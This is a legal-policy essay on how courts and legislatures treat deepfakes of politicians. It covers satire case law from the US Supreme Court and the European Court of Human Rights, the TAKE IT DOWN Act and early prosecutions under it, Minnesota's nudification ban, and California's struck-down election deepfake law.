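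The US Supreme Court's decision in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) depended on the jury's finding that nobody would believe the parody. If Hustler had released the interview as a realistic video in Falwell's own voice, a jury might have found that viewers would take it for a confession, and his claims for libel and emotional distress could then both have succeeded. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Court confirmed that the First Amendment protects statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person. Under that rule, a disclaimer is only evidence of what viewers understood, so it proves little if they cannot read it or someone has cropped it out.

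### A photographed face on a painted body

The closest precedent for a sexual deepfake made as art is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007). In 1998 the Secession, an independent gallery in Vienna, exhibited "Apocalypse", a painting by Otto Mühl that showed 34 people, many of them public figures, in sexual positions. Mühl painted the naked bodies but used enlarged newspaper photographs for the heads, and put black bars over some of the eyes. The painting showed Meischberger, a member of parliament and former general secretary of the right-wing Freedom Party, in sexual acts with the party's leader, Jörg Haider, and with Mother Teresa. During the exhibition a visitor covered that part of the canvas with red paint.

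Meischberger sued under a section of Austria's Copyright Act rather than for defamation. The section forbids publishing a person's picture if this injures their legitimate interests, whether or not the picture makes a false claim. The first court dismissed his case, saying that the painting resembled a comic strip and obviously did not represent reality, although it accepted that such a picture could still degrade someone. An appeal court banned the gallery from exhibiting the work and awarded him 20,000 schillings, about €1,450. It held that an artist goes too far by deforming a person's image with imaginary elements when the satirical aim is not evident.

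The Strasbourg judges ruled by four votes to three that the ban violated artistic freedom. The majority called the painting a caricature, because only the heads were photographs and the bodies were unrealistic. They described satire as a form of art and social commentary that uses exaggeration and distortion to provoke. Courts, they said, must examine any interference with it "with particular care". They read the scene as a comment on Meischberger's public role, possibly a counter-attack on a party that had criticised Mühl's work. They added that he was among the less famous people in the picture, that the red paint had covered his body, and that the ban had no limit in time or place.

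Judge Loucaides dissented. He argued that the effect on the observer counts, whatever the painter meant to convey, and he could find no message in the work. Judges Spielmann and Jebens accepted that it might be satire but thought that human dignity should prevail. They cited a 1987 decision in which Germany's Constitutional Court refused to protect cartoons that showed a politician as a pig copulating with another pig in judicial robes. They also quoted the legal scholar Eric Barendt, who wrote that parody should be no excuse for a magazine that "uses a computerized image to portray her naked".

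Mühl's painting has the main features of a sexual deepfake: a real politician's photographed face, an invented naked body and no consent. But it is a weak precedent for defending one. A generated video would have no painted bodies, black bars or red paint, and it would usually show one person, where Mühl showed 34. A single changed vote would also have reversed the result. The judges on both sides agreed that the painting did not portray reality but disagreed over whether that was enough to excuse the humiliation, so a test of deception cannot settle the question for sexual images.

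### A puppet, a placard and a dog

The Strasbourg court has protected mockery of officials much more consistently when it does not involve sexual imagery. During the 2004 carnival in the small Portuguese town of Mortágua, Ricardo Alves da Silva drove around with a plaster puppet of the mayor in his van. A sign advertised "Set-Narba" enterprises, spelling the mayor's surname, Abrantes, backwards. A blue bag, a Portuguese symbol of slush money, lay beside the puppet, and a loudspeaker promised municipal jobs to the families of people who gave their vote. A Portuguese court convicted him of aggravated defamation, fined him €1,400 and ordered him to pay the mayor €3,000.

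In *Affaire Alves da Silva c. Portugal* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation. It said that people could hardly have taken the accusations literally in a carnival setting, and that even if they had, a politician must tolerate more criticism, especially when it is satire. The second half of that reasoning needs care when the image looks real. A viewer of satire may come to believe that the scene happened, that the criticism behind it is fair, or both. Nobody in Mortágua thought the puppet was the mayor, but its maker surely hoped people would suspect the mayor of trading jobs for votes. A legal test for deepfakes should consider only whether viewers would believe the scene happened, because satire usually tries to persuade people of the criticism.

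Satire can work without distortion. In February 2008 President Nicolas Sarkozy told a farmer who had refused to shake his hand, "Casse toi pov'con" ("Get lost, you sad prick"). That August an activist, Hervé Eon, waved a placard with the same words as the president's entourage was about to pass. A court gave him a suspended €30 fine for insulting the president. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the French judges reasoned that if he had meant only to give a lesson in manners, he would have put words such as "you shouldn't say" before the phrase.

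They were in effect asking satirists to label their jokes. In *Eon v. France* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of expression. Eon's placard repeated the president's own remark word for word, and it worked as satire because the remark was already famous. France later reformed its law, according to the Council of Europe's *Eon v. France*.

The collage in the European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Dickinson c. Turquie* (2021) is closer to a manipulated image. Michael Dickinson, a British collage artist who taught in Istanbul, put a photograph of the head of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, on the body of a dog. The dog had a missile for a tail, a dollar bill in its mouth and a leash patterned like the American flag. The blanket on its back read "We will not be Bush's dog". Prosecutors charged the organiser of the event where the collage was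 shown, and Dickinson displayed it at the courthouse on the day of the hearing in September 2006. Police arrested him, and he spent three days in custody. A court acquitted him, but after the prosecutor appealed, it fined him 7,080 lira, about €3,000, and suspended the judgment for five years.

The Turkish court said that viewers would first see the humiliation of a prime minister and would understand the link to the war in Iraq only after an explanation. It also concluded that the artist had not acted in good faith, noting that his earlier collages had mostly used religious motifs. The Strasbourg judges readily saw references to the war in the missile, the money and the leash. They accepted that much of Turkish society might find the image degrading but classed it as a value judgment with enough basis in fact, since Erdoğan had supported the occupation. As in *Şorli*, they also held that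 suspending the judgment did not undo the harm.

Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2021), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Dickinson v Turkey*, think the most important point is that the prosecution by itself breached Article 10. The proceedings lasted about three years and ten months, so a deepfake law that recognised satire only at trial would have done very little to protect Dickinson.

### Other people in the picture

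*Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu v. Portugal* (European Court of Human Rights, 2022) concerned a municipal assembly member who had posted three cartoons by someone else on his blog. They showed the mayor as a donkey and the mayor's closest colleague, a woman, as a sow "with sensual attributes". Portuguese courts read this as a claim that she was debauched and having an affair with the mayor. The courts fined the blogger €1,800 and held him jointly liable for damages.

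The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed. It accepted that the cartoons echoed regrettable stereotypes about women in power, but found that they belonged to a series about local politics, that all the pigs were undressed, and that the mayor and Ms E.G. never touched or kissed. The blogger's own comments attacked the council's leadership and said nothing about her private life. The Portuguese courts had also assumed that the internet brought a wider audience without checking how many people read the blog. Voorhoof (2022), in *Patrício Monteiro Telo de Abreu v. Portugal*, places the case near the line between political satire and sexist hate speech. Several of these findings would not hold for a realistic clip of the two officials kissing, because it would present as a real event something the cartoons at most hinted at.

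The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Mladina d.d. Ljubljana v. Slovenia (No. 2)* (2026) concerned two photographs that the Slovenian weekly Mladina printed side by side in 2011. One showed an opposition politician, B.G., with his wife and three young children, and the other was a similar picture of the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and his family. They appeared in the satirical section under the headline "Not every Dr G. is Dr Goebbels". B.G. objected that the comparison was with a man who had murdered his own children, and that it had harmed his wife and children as well as him. Slovenian courts found nothing unlawful in the text but held that the photographs compared two families, which went beyond politics. They ordered an apology and €3,000 in compensation.

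The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation in January 2026. They thought an average reader of Mladina would see a comparison of two politicians' methods, including the use of their families to win support. B.G. had himself put his family in front of the press. His own claim could not rest on the injury to his children, who had won €14,000 in separate proceedings, or to his wife, who had settled with the magazine.

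Separating a father's claim from his children's is sensible, though a little artificial when he is upset about what happened to them. If politicians could sue on behalf of everyone pictured with them, they could use a family photograph to block criticism. The children keep their own right to sue, and the same should hold for a child whose face appears in a deepfake of a minister.

The judges also relied on the magazine's limited, specialised audience and noted that the pictures had not appeared in audiovisual media, which often have a more immediate and powerful effect. Neither point would help defend a deepfake video on a large platform.

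### When satire loses

On the day of the 11 September 2001 attacks, the cartoonist Denis Leroy drew the collapsing towers with the caption "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it", a play on a Sony slogan. A Basque weekly printed the drawing two days later (Voorhoof 2009, *Case of Leroy v. France*). French courts convicted him of complicity in condoning terrorism and fined him €1,500. Leroy said the cartoon expressed only his opposition to America. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the fine (ECHR Blog 2008, *Judgment on Apology of Terrorism*). Its main reasons were that the drawing appeared very soon after the attacks and could stir up violence in the sensitive Basque region (The Future of Free Speech, *Application Number 3619/03*).

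*The Disinformation Dilemma* (Enarsson, 2025) describes a similar outcome in *Z.B. v. France* (2021). A man had sent his three-year-old nephew to nursery school in a T-shirt with terrorist slogans and said it was a joke. The Court found no violation because France had a legitimate aim in preventing the glorification of mass violence. In *Bonnet v. France* (2022), the Court rejected a complaint from a website's publication director who had been convicted over a cartoon that insulted Jews and denied the Holocaust. According to Law and Pluralism's *Bonnet v. France*, the Court did so because such a message contributes nothing to a debate in the public interest.

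Leroy and Z.B. lost because their jokes celebrated killing, and Bonnet lost because his cartoon attacked a religious and ethnic group. Laws on terrorism and hate speech already cover such messages, so a deepfake law does not need to repeat those bans. None of the three lost because someone mistook the work for fact or because it offended an official.

### What judges look for

Protection for satire extends beyond artists. *Artistic expression*, the European Court of Human Rights' summary of its case law, counts as satire a humorous advertising campaign that used celebrities' names. Five considerations recur in the judgments, and realism affects each differently.

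1. Exaggeration. The Court mentions it most often, and a realistic deepfake may have none in its surface. But Eon's placard and Mladina's photographs were exact copies of real things, so exaggeration cannot be a requirement. An absurd scene, such as a politician dancing for nuclear power, can signal a joke as clearly as a distorted face.

2. Context. A carnival, a gallery or a satirical section tells people how to take what they see. A video file loses its context as soon as someone downloads and reposts it, so this factor is much less stable online.

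3. A subject of public interest. Realism makes no difference here. Foreign policy, jobs for votes and campaign spending are matters of debate whether the image is a woodcut or a generated video.

4. The audience's likely understanding. In American law this is close to decisive. In Europe it is one factor, and the Court trusts readers. Enarsson cites *Nikowitz v. Austria* (2007), where Austrian courts had worried that an unfocused reader would miss the irony in an article about an injured athlete, and the Strasbourg judges were not convinced. She cautions that a magazine's readers may not be a fair guide to people scrolling through social media.

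5. The effect on third parties. Wives, children and minorities may be hurt by a joke aimed at a politician. A realistic fake adds the people it deceives, and these may be the voters of a whole country.

### Intent or perception

Enarsson warns of a "satire loophole". The EU's code of conduct on disinformation excludes satire and parody from its definition of disinformation, so someone who wants to mislead voters can pass off a forgery as a joke. Labels do not solve the problem, because they easily disappear as people share a clip. In principle, she distinguishes satire, which aims to entertain and provoke, from disinformation, which aims to deceive. But she concedes that platforms can seldom find out who first posted something or why, and that spread and reach may be a better guide for them. She also cites scholars who want even the European Court of Human Rights to put the risk of harm ahead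 of intent, because harm is less subjective.

Intent is a poor starting point because courts have to guess at it. The French court inferred Eon's intent from the lack of a few explanatory words, and the Turkish court inferred Dickinson's from his earlier choice of subjects. Both guessed against the person who had mocked the head of government or state. Testing for an intent to hurt doesn't help either, since the court in *Falwell* accepted that cartoonists have one. Harm is an even worse dividing line unless it means harm through deception, because successful ridicule also damages its target.

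Viewers' perception is easier for an outsider to check than the maker's intent, and a forger cannot change it afterwards by claiming to have been joking. But courts should ask only whether a reasonable viewer, coming across the clip where the defendant published it, would believe that the event had happened. Judge Loucaides and the Turkish court instead asked whether an observer would detect a message, which makes protection depend on how clever the joke is. Under the narrower test, Falwell's interview, Mühl's painting and Dickinson's dog would easily be protected. The false report of Catherine Connolly's withdrawal would not be, even if its maker called it satire, so the test would close most of the loophole.

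A criminal offence also needs an intent to deceive, or a satirist would be guilty because strangers missed the joke. The ad about Senator Jon Ossoff's beauty treatments is a hard case because the group behind it may have wanted viewers to believe the footage or only to laugh at him. A court might reasonably require a clearer label on the ad without convicting anyone.

Whether a clip counts as satire can change when someone reposts it. Suppose a comedy programme broadcasts a fake resignation speech under its own logo, and a stranger cuts out the logo and reposts the speech as news on the night before a vote. If courts judge each publication in its own setting, they would treat the broadcast as satire and the repost as a forgery.

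## Sexual deepfakes: protecting officials as people

The wrong in a sexual deepfake is that the maker has used a person's face and body without permission, whether or not viewers believe the clip. Asking whether viewers would believe a clip therefore works for most political deepfakes but not for sexual ones. Ministers have private lives like anyone else, and holding office doesn't change the wrong done to them, so a single offence should cover everybody, with the same defences and the same maximum penalty.

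A heavier penalty for sexual deepfakes of officials would bring back the special protection that courts have rejected. Excluding public figures, on the theory that politicians must tolerate more, would misread the same cases. Those cases concern criticism of public conduct, which a forged sex scene seldom contains. The harm can also be severe. Roth and Gotsis cite a 2026 article in The Lancet Psychiatry reporting that victims of deepfakes frequently suffer acute anxiety, insomnia and intrusive memories, and in extreme cases post-traumatic stress disorder.

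### Who the images show

The best-known count comes from the American Sunlight Project, a think tank that studies disinformation. Its December 2024 report, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, found 35,239 mentions of 26 members of the US Congress on eleven websites that specialise in sexual deepfakes. Twenty-five of the 26 were women. Nearly one in six women in Congress appeared on the sites, compared with one in 386 men.

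The researchers built a search engine that looked for members' names, abbreviations and nicknames, according to The Markup's *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2024). They therefore counted mentions rather than separate images, although the group's own release also uses the word "pieces" of abuse. The group's claim that women were 70 times more likely to be targets depends on there being only one male target, and a second would have roughly halved the figure. But a gap of 25 women to one man, in a Congress where men far outnumber women, is too wide to be an accident of the search.

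Most of the material disappeared soon after the researchers warned the members' offices. The researchers could not explain why, but they doubted that a woman without a congressional office would get such a quick response.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. Shultz's *Who Gets Deepfaked?* gives preliminary results from a search of two dozen deepfake sites for about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies. Dozens appeared, and gender was by far the strongest predictor of who did. Legislators in countries with explicit laws against the abuse were less likely to appear, which Shultz reads as a mild deterrent effect. With only eight countries, the difference could also come from language or the choice of sites. Shultz works for the American Sunlight Project, so this is not an independent check on the group's first count.

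Counts of all deepfakes look different from counts of sexual ones. TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most deepfaked US politician* describes an analysis of 156 recorded incidents involving serving US officials, and Donald Trump was the subject of 90. A ban on every deepfake of an official would therefore often protect the country's most powerful man, while a ban on sexual deepfakes would mainly protect women.

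Evidence that the abuse keeps women out of office is thinner. The Markup reports that Susanna Gibson narrowly lost a legislative race in Virginia after a Republican operative gave the Washington Post recordings of sexually explicit livestreams she had made with her husband. Young women later told her that fear of similar treatment had put them off running. Her account is an anecdote, though, and the recordings were real, not deepfakes. The same article reports that 41% of women aged 18 to 29 censor themselves to avoid online harassment, but that figure covers harassment of every kind. None of this measures how many women decided not to run because of deepfakes. Even without that evidence, the injury to the person in the image is enough to justify the offence.

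Blackmailers seem to be motivated more by money than by their target's gender. At least four of the ten Malaysian politicians they threatened in September 2025 were men. The first to report a threat, the MP Wong Chen, was given three days to pay or have a fake video of him posted on social media, according to Bernama's *Four Reports Of AI Video Blackmail Attempts Targeting Elected Officials Received* (2025). Chan Foong Hin, a deputy minister, told reporters that he considered it a scam with no political motive (The Vibes' *Govt vows firm action over AI-generated blackmail emails sent to nine lawmakers* (2025)). The national police chief also suspected a financial motive (Focus Malaysia's *PDRM probes AI-generated porn threats against 10 politicians*).

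Singapore had a similar case ten months earlier. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024) reports more than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies.

These statements by police, ministers and recipients are good evidence that the threats arrived, but weaker evidence that any video existed, because the emails contained only what looked like screenshots. A law against threats should therefore not require the prosecution to produce a finished video. Malaysian police investigated under the ordinary blackmail offence and a broad offence of improper use of networks, which the communications minister described as a ban on sending offensive messages with intent to threaten. The word "offensive" adds nothing useful to a blackmail case, and in a new statute it could catch satire.

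### The American offence, element by element

The main US law on sexual deepfakes is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It has separate offences for real and forged intimate images, and for images of adults and minors. To convict someone of the offence covering forged images of adults, prosecutors must prove seven things beyond reasonable doubt.

1. The defendant knowingly published the image through an online service. Making it is not enough. The Act does not define "publish", and Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), written by lawyers who advise Congress, warns that a court might not count an email to one person.

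2. It shows an identifiable adult. A face is sufficient, but so is a likeness or a distinguishing feature such as a birthmark. An image of an invented person falls outside the offence, because there is nobody whose body or privacy the maker has violated.

3. It is a "digital forgery". The image must be an "intimate visual depiction", which Willkie's *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025) summarises as one showing genitals, the pubic area, the anus, female nipples or sexually explicit conduct. A reasonable person viewing it as a whole must also find it indistinguishable from an authentic image of the individual. This leaves out cartoons and obvious collages. It may also give abusers a way out, since a defendant could argue that a watermark reading "AI" makes the whole image distinguishable. A drafter can prevent that by telling courts to ignore labels when they judge realism.

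4. The person did not consent to publication. Consent has to be affirmative, conscious and voluntary, and agreeing to the making of an image does not count as agreeing to its release.

5. The person had not voluntarily exposed "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting. This limit makes sense for real photographs. It does little for a forgery, because the scene never took place.

6. What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern.

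7. The publisher meant to cause harm, or the publication did cause it. Psychological, financial and reputational harm all count.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish a forged image of an adult, for instance to extort money, carries up to 18 months, while the same threat with a real image carries up to two years. Neither the offence nor the penalties depend on the victim's office. The Act has exceptions for police work, legal proceedings, medicine, science and education, and for people who publish images of themselves. It has none for art, satire or news, so these are protected only when they don't meet every element of the offence.

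Federal prosecutors decide whether to bring a case. The Act gives victims no express right to sue, and NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* explains that courts have not settled whether a 2022 law that lets people sue over real intimate images also covers forgeries.

In New South Wales, the Crimes Act makes it an offence to create a sexually explicit deepfake as well as to distribute one, according to Roth and Gotsis. A victim can therefore go to the police before the image spreads, and prosecutors don't have to argue over what "publish" means. The drawback is that the law also covers a deepfake its maker never showed to anyone.

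The New South Wales law is closer to the American law on content, because it covers a sexualised image only if the image is explicit. In neighbouring Victoria, a media outlet published a picture of the MP Georgie Purcell that had been altered to enlarge her breasts and make her clothes more revealing, which she called objectification. Such a picture can be degrading, but a drafter who makes "sexualised" the test will struggle to exclude a caricature of a minister in a swimsuit.

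American courts will probably uphold the core of the federal offence. The Congressional Research Service says they could apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, most of them under that test. Many of the arguments in those cases concerned the privacy lost when a real image is published. Because a forgery reveals nothing private, the government will have to rely more on the victim's humiliation and the use of their likeness.

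### The first cases

The first known conviction came from Ohio and involved harassment, not satire. James Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and harassed at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio (*Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*). He made a video of one victim having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers. He also threatened rape and put the faces of local boys into sexual scenes. On 7 April 2026, he pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse.

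In September a judge sentenced him to 15 years (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The forgery offence allows at most two years for an image of an adult, so most of the sentence must be for his other crimes. Ohio had no law specifically on deepfakes.

On 19 May 2026, exactly a year after the Act became law, federal agents arrested two apparently unconnected men. *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, describes the charges. Cornelius Shannon, 51, of New Jersey, allegedly posted at least 360 albums showing about 90 women, which drew millions of views. Arturo Hernandez, 20, of Texas, allegedly posted about 113 albums showing about 50 women, which drew nearly a million views.

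Offenhartz (2026), in *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*, adds that at least 240 of Shannon's albums featured female politicians, musicians and singers, and that Hernandez's victims included recent high school graduates. Both men face up to two years in prison if convicted. The same charge covers an elected official and a teenager, so the cases show how an offence works in practice when it applies regardless of the victim's office.

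In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized the domains of websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026)).

### A naked president

In July 2025 the animated comedy South Park ended an episode with a deepfake of Trump walking naked through a desert, with genitals that talk. American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act Addressing Free Speech and Privacy Concerns* notes that Trump had promoted the bill in his address to Congress on 4 March. He said in that speech that he would use it for himself, because nobody was treated worse online.

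Supporters answered that the bill is narrow. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Bond, 2025), a memorandum to House members by a former Justice Department official, called the bill a "constitutional, targeted approach". The criminal offence largely fits that description. A president cannot use it against an insulting cartoon or a fake speech, because neither shows anything intimate. But it does cover a forged nude of a president, and the prosecutors who would bring the case work for a department that answers to him. The South Park clip is therefore a fair test of the wording.

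Several elements are easy to prove. The broadcaster published the clip knowingly, Trump is identifiable, and nobody suggests that he consented. Harm is also easy to prove, since effective ridicule damages a reputation. The outcome would depend on how realistic the clip is and whether it addresses a matter of public concern.

The makers have a strong defence on realism, because a reasonable viewer who watches the whole clip would see the genitals talk and not mistake it for authentic footage. But that defence applies only to the clip as broadcast. Someone could cut out a few seconds of the naked figure walking, and the excerpt might well pass as real.

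The public concern element is less certain. The Congressional Research Service thinks it probably refers to the First Amendment concept of public concern, which covers speech relating to "any matter of political, social, or other concern to the community". Mockery of a sitting president easily meets that test, even if it is crude. But the statute applies that phrase to "what is depicted". A prosecutor could argue that the clip depicts a man's naked body, which is not a matter of public concern, and that the political message is irrelevant.

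If courts accept the prosecutor's reading, the public-concern element will protect almost no satire that uses nudity. If they read it very broadly, a defendant such as Shannon could claim that any picture of a female politician is of public concern because she is a politician. A drafter can avoid both results by making the test whether the publication comments on a matter of public concern, and by stating that the depicted person's job or fame does not by itself make an image a matter of public concern.

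An express artistic exception would give comedians more certainty. A broadcaster's lawyers could rely on it before a programme airs, and a court could dismiss a weak case without deciding how lifelike a naked body looks. It would also protect satire that needs realism, such as a photorealistic image of a leader as the emperor with no clothes.

But anyone who posts forged pornography of a congresswoman could also invoke an exception for art or parody, and her protection would then depend on a judge's view of the image's artistic merit. The Strasbourg judges split four to three on that kind of question in the Austrian painting case, even though the bodies were painted. It is better to require realism, which already excludes paintings and puppets, and to add a clear public concern element for the few realistic images that make a political point. Some realistic satire will remain at risk, but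 that is a smaller loss than an exception that anyone could use against the victims, who are usually women.

These limits apply only to the crime, since the Act's separate removal duty has no public concern element.

### Regulating the tool

Minnesota's law of 7 May 2026, which passed by 197 votes to one, regulates the software. It bans AI products that "nudify" people by altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original did not show. The ban applies only if the result is realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the individual. It is a civil ban and took effect on 1 August.

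xAI, the company that makes the Grok chatbot and its image generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) sets out the state's defence and describes xAI's case. The company argued that the law restricts speech because of its content, and it pointed to harmless uses of its product such as dinosaur colouring pages for kindergartens.

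The state replied that a toolmaker has no free speech interest in what its users create, and that the ban regulates a product feature. It also noted that xAI's rules already forbid users to nudify real people. It cited lawsuits including one in which a British MP who had criticised xAI's owner, Elon Musk, sued over fake images that Grok users had made of her.

A federal judge refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. The extracts published in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) stress the harm that such tools do and xAI's delay of nearly three months before suing, but neither point settles whether the ban is constitutional.

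The state says the ban does not affect parody, because by definition nobody could reasonably take parody as fact. That is right for a naked president with talking genitals. It is less convincing when a satirist depicts an official as the emperor with no clothes, because the satirist wants a lifelike body and a viewer might think it is real. The loss to satire is limited, because the law exempts services that require technical skill from the user, and a satirist can still draw, paint or edit by hand.

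Sinar Project's *Malaysia grapples with AI legal grey zone* quotes Melissa Lim, who argues against criminalising the AI tool. She says pornography is illegal whether someone films it, draws it or generates it with AI. That reasoning suits Malaysia better than countries where pornography is lawful and the offence depends on consent.

A ban on tools can prevent images that would never be prosecuted. The attorney general's office cites an estimate that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the eleven days after a new editing feature appeared, 23,000 of which seemed to show children. But such a ban is easiest to enforce against large companies such as xAI. Among advertisers of nudification apps whose disclosures were genuine, Shultz traced most to Southeast Asia. Minnesota will find it much harder to enforce a ban against them, so a ban on tools can supplement an offence of publishing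 the images but cannot replace it.

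## Election deepfakes: which bans survive in court

An election deepfake, unlike a sexual one, can harm voters without hurting the person it depicts. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. It told Democrats to save their votes for November, as though voting in the primary would stop them from voting again later. The call targeted people who might stay at home and did nothing to Biden's reputation.

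Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the call and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, fined him $6 million. State prosecutors charged him with 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22. He had argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it. Juries don't give reasons, so we can't know which argument worked. A drafter can address both arguments by covering any public vote and basing the offence on what the message tells people about voting, regardless of whose voice it uses.

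### The evidence for a law

California's legislators cited the New Hampshire call to justify a ban on election deepfakes. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the ban in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), but it accepted the call as an example of a real threat. The disagreement in court was about how much speech a state may restrict in response.

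Roth and Gotsis report an Australian Senate committee's view that deepfakes early in a campaign are likely to attack reputations, those close to polling day can confuse people about how to vote, and those released afterwards can spread false claims of fraud. A law against deepfakes that confuse people about how to vote is the easiest to justify, because officials can check their claims against the voting rules and there is little time to correct them.

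Two experiments, which measured reputation but not votes, make a ban harder to defend. Dan (2025) found evidence that fake scandals harm innocent politicians, but also that journalists' fact checks, which restrict no one's speech, can undo most of the harm. In Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2024), the less plausible deepfakes did more damage. This suggests that a legal test based on reputational harm will catch clips in which politicians say things they would never say, as they often do in satire.

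Expert witnesses in the California litigation disagreed about the size of deepfakes' effects. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), written for the law's opponents, quotes their expert, Christopher Lucas, who found the effects on beliefs, attitudes and trust small or statistically insignificant compared with those of false text. According to the brief, the state's expert conceded that research on viewers was limited. A party's brief selects the passages that most help its side, and the judge read the state's evidence as showing that deepfakes can influence voters.

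The court agreed with California that the danger justified regulation but still ruled against the state, so better proof of harm would not have been enough to save the ban. California needed evidence that fact checks, public education and existing laws would fail.

### California's AB 2839

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". On 26 July 2024 he posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that anyone who criticised her was sexist and racist. *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal". Newsom signed two bills on 17 September, and Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute,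 2024), a case history by his lawyers.

One bill, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly and "with malice" distributing election material that contained deepfakes. The ban began 120 days before an election and in some cases continued for 60 days afterwards, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes.

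AB 2839 covered "materially deceptive" media, meaning audio or visual content intentionally created or altered by digital means that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. It banned fakes of candidates or elected officials that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. It also banned fakes of election officials, ballots, voting machines and polling places that were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. Satire was exempt only if it carried a prescribed label, a requirement the judge also found unconstitutional.

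Judge John Mendez suspended California's election deepfake law in October 2024 and ruled against it on 29 August 2025. The state had compared the law to long-accepted rules against defamation and fraud. The Supreme Court said in *Garrison* that the Constitution does not protect deliberate lies, but in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) it struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat speech as unprotected merely because it is false. A legislature generally has to tie the lie to a recognised kind of harm, such as defamation or fraud.

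Mendez found that AB 2839 went further than fraud or defamation law. Fraud requires that someone relied on a lie and was harmed by it, while AB 2839 required only that harm was likely. AB 2839 also covered harm to "electoral prospects," which goes beyond the harm to reputation that defamation law covers. Because it singled out speech by subject, it had to pass strict scrutiny, which meant California had to use the least restrictive means of protecting its elections.

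The ban was also one-sided, because it outlawed a realistic fake that damaged a candidate but not one that showed the same candidate rescuing a child from a fire. Mendez called this viewpoint discrimination, which American courts treat as especially suspect. In the sample of clips from the 2024 presidential election, seven of the 15 realistic ones were flattering, so the ban left out almost half of them.

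Mendez's objection that the law punishes only damaging fakes is not fully convincing, because defamation law also punishes only damaging falsehoods and is not considered unconstitutional for that reason. The objection is stronger against a test of whether a fake harms a candidate's electoral prospects. But banning flattering fakes as well would make the law cover even more speech. A rule against false information about voting avoids the problem because it applies whichever candidate the lie helps.

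Mendez found that AB 2839 departed furthest from the traditional limits on speech in who could sue. Defamation law lets the injured person sue, but under AB 2839 anyone who received the content could seek an injunction, damages and legal fees, even from someone who had only reposted it. The government could also seek an injunction. A candidate's supporters could have sued every critic who shared a clip, and the cost of defending such cases would deter people from sharing clips even if they could win in court.

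He also found the law too vague. He gave the example of an AI video in which a candidate calls for open borders. Such a video might please the candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody could predict whether it would harm the campaign. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody that led to the lawsuit was illegal, which suggests that ordinary people would struggle to tell what the law bans.

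California argued that parody was safe because it doesn't claim to be an authentic record. Mendez answered that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and that the state had earlier said a voter might believe the Harris clip. That clip had a lifelike voice but an absurd script, so a reasonable-viewer test protects satire reliably only if courts consider the whole work, including what the speaker says.

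The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suggested several narrower laws. California could ban only false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation, or only demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Or it could allow only candidates who had suffered harm to sue.

If the law required proof of actual interference, prosecutors in the New Hampshire case would need to find voters who stayed home because of the call. A rule that let only injured candidates sue would exclude the call's victims, who were voters. Restricting the ban to false statements about voting is the most promising option, but drafters should extend it to statements about who may vote and what effect a vote has. The New Hampshire recording gave the right date but misled people about the consequences of voting.

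The Supreme Court has also given some support to a law of this kind. In a 2018 case about political clothing at polling places, it said it did not doubt that states could prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. That remark was not part of the decision, and neither were Mendez's suggestions, so a drafter can treat them as good indications but not guarantees.

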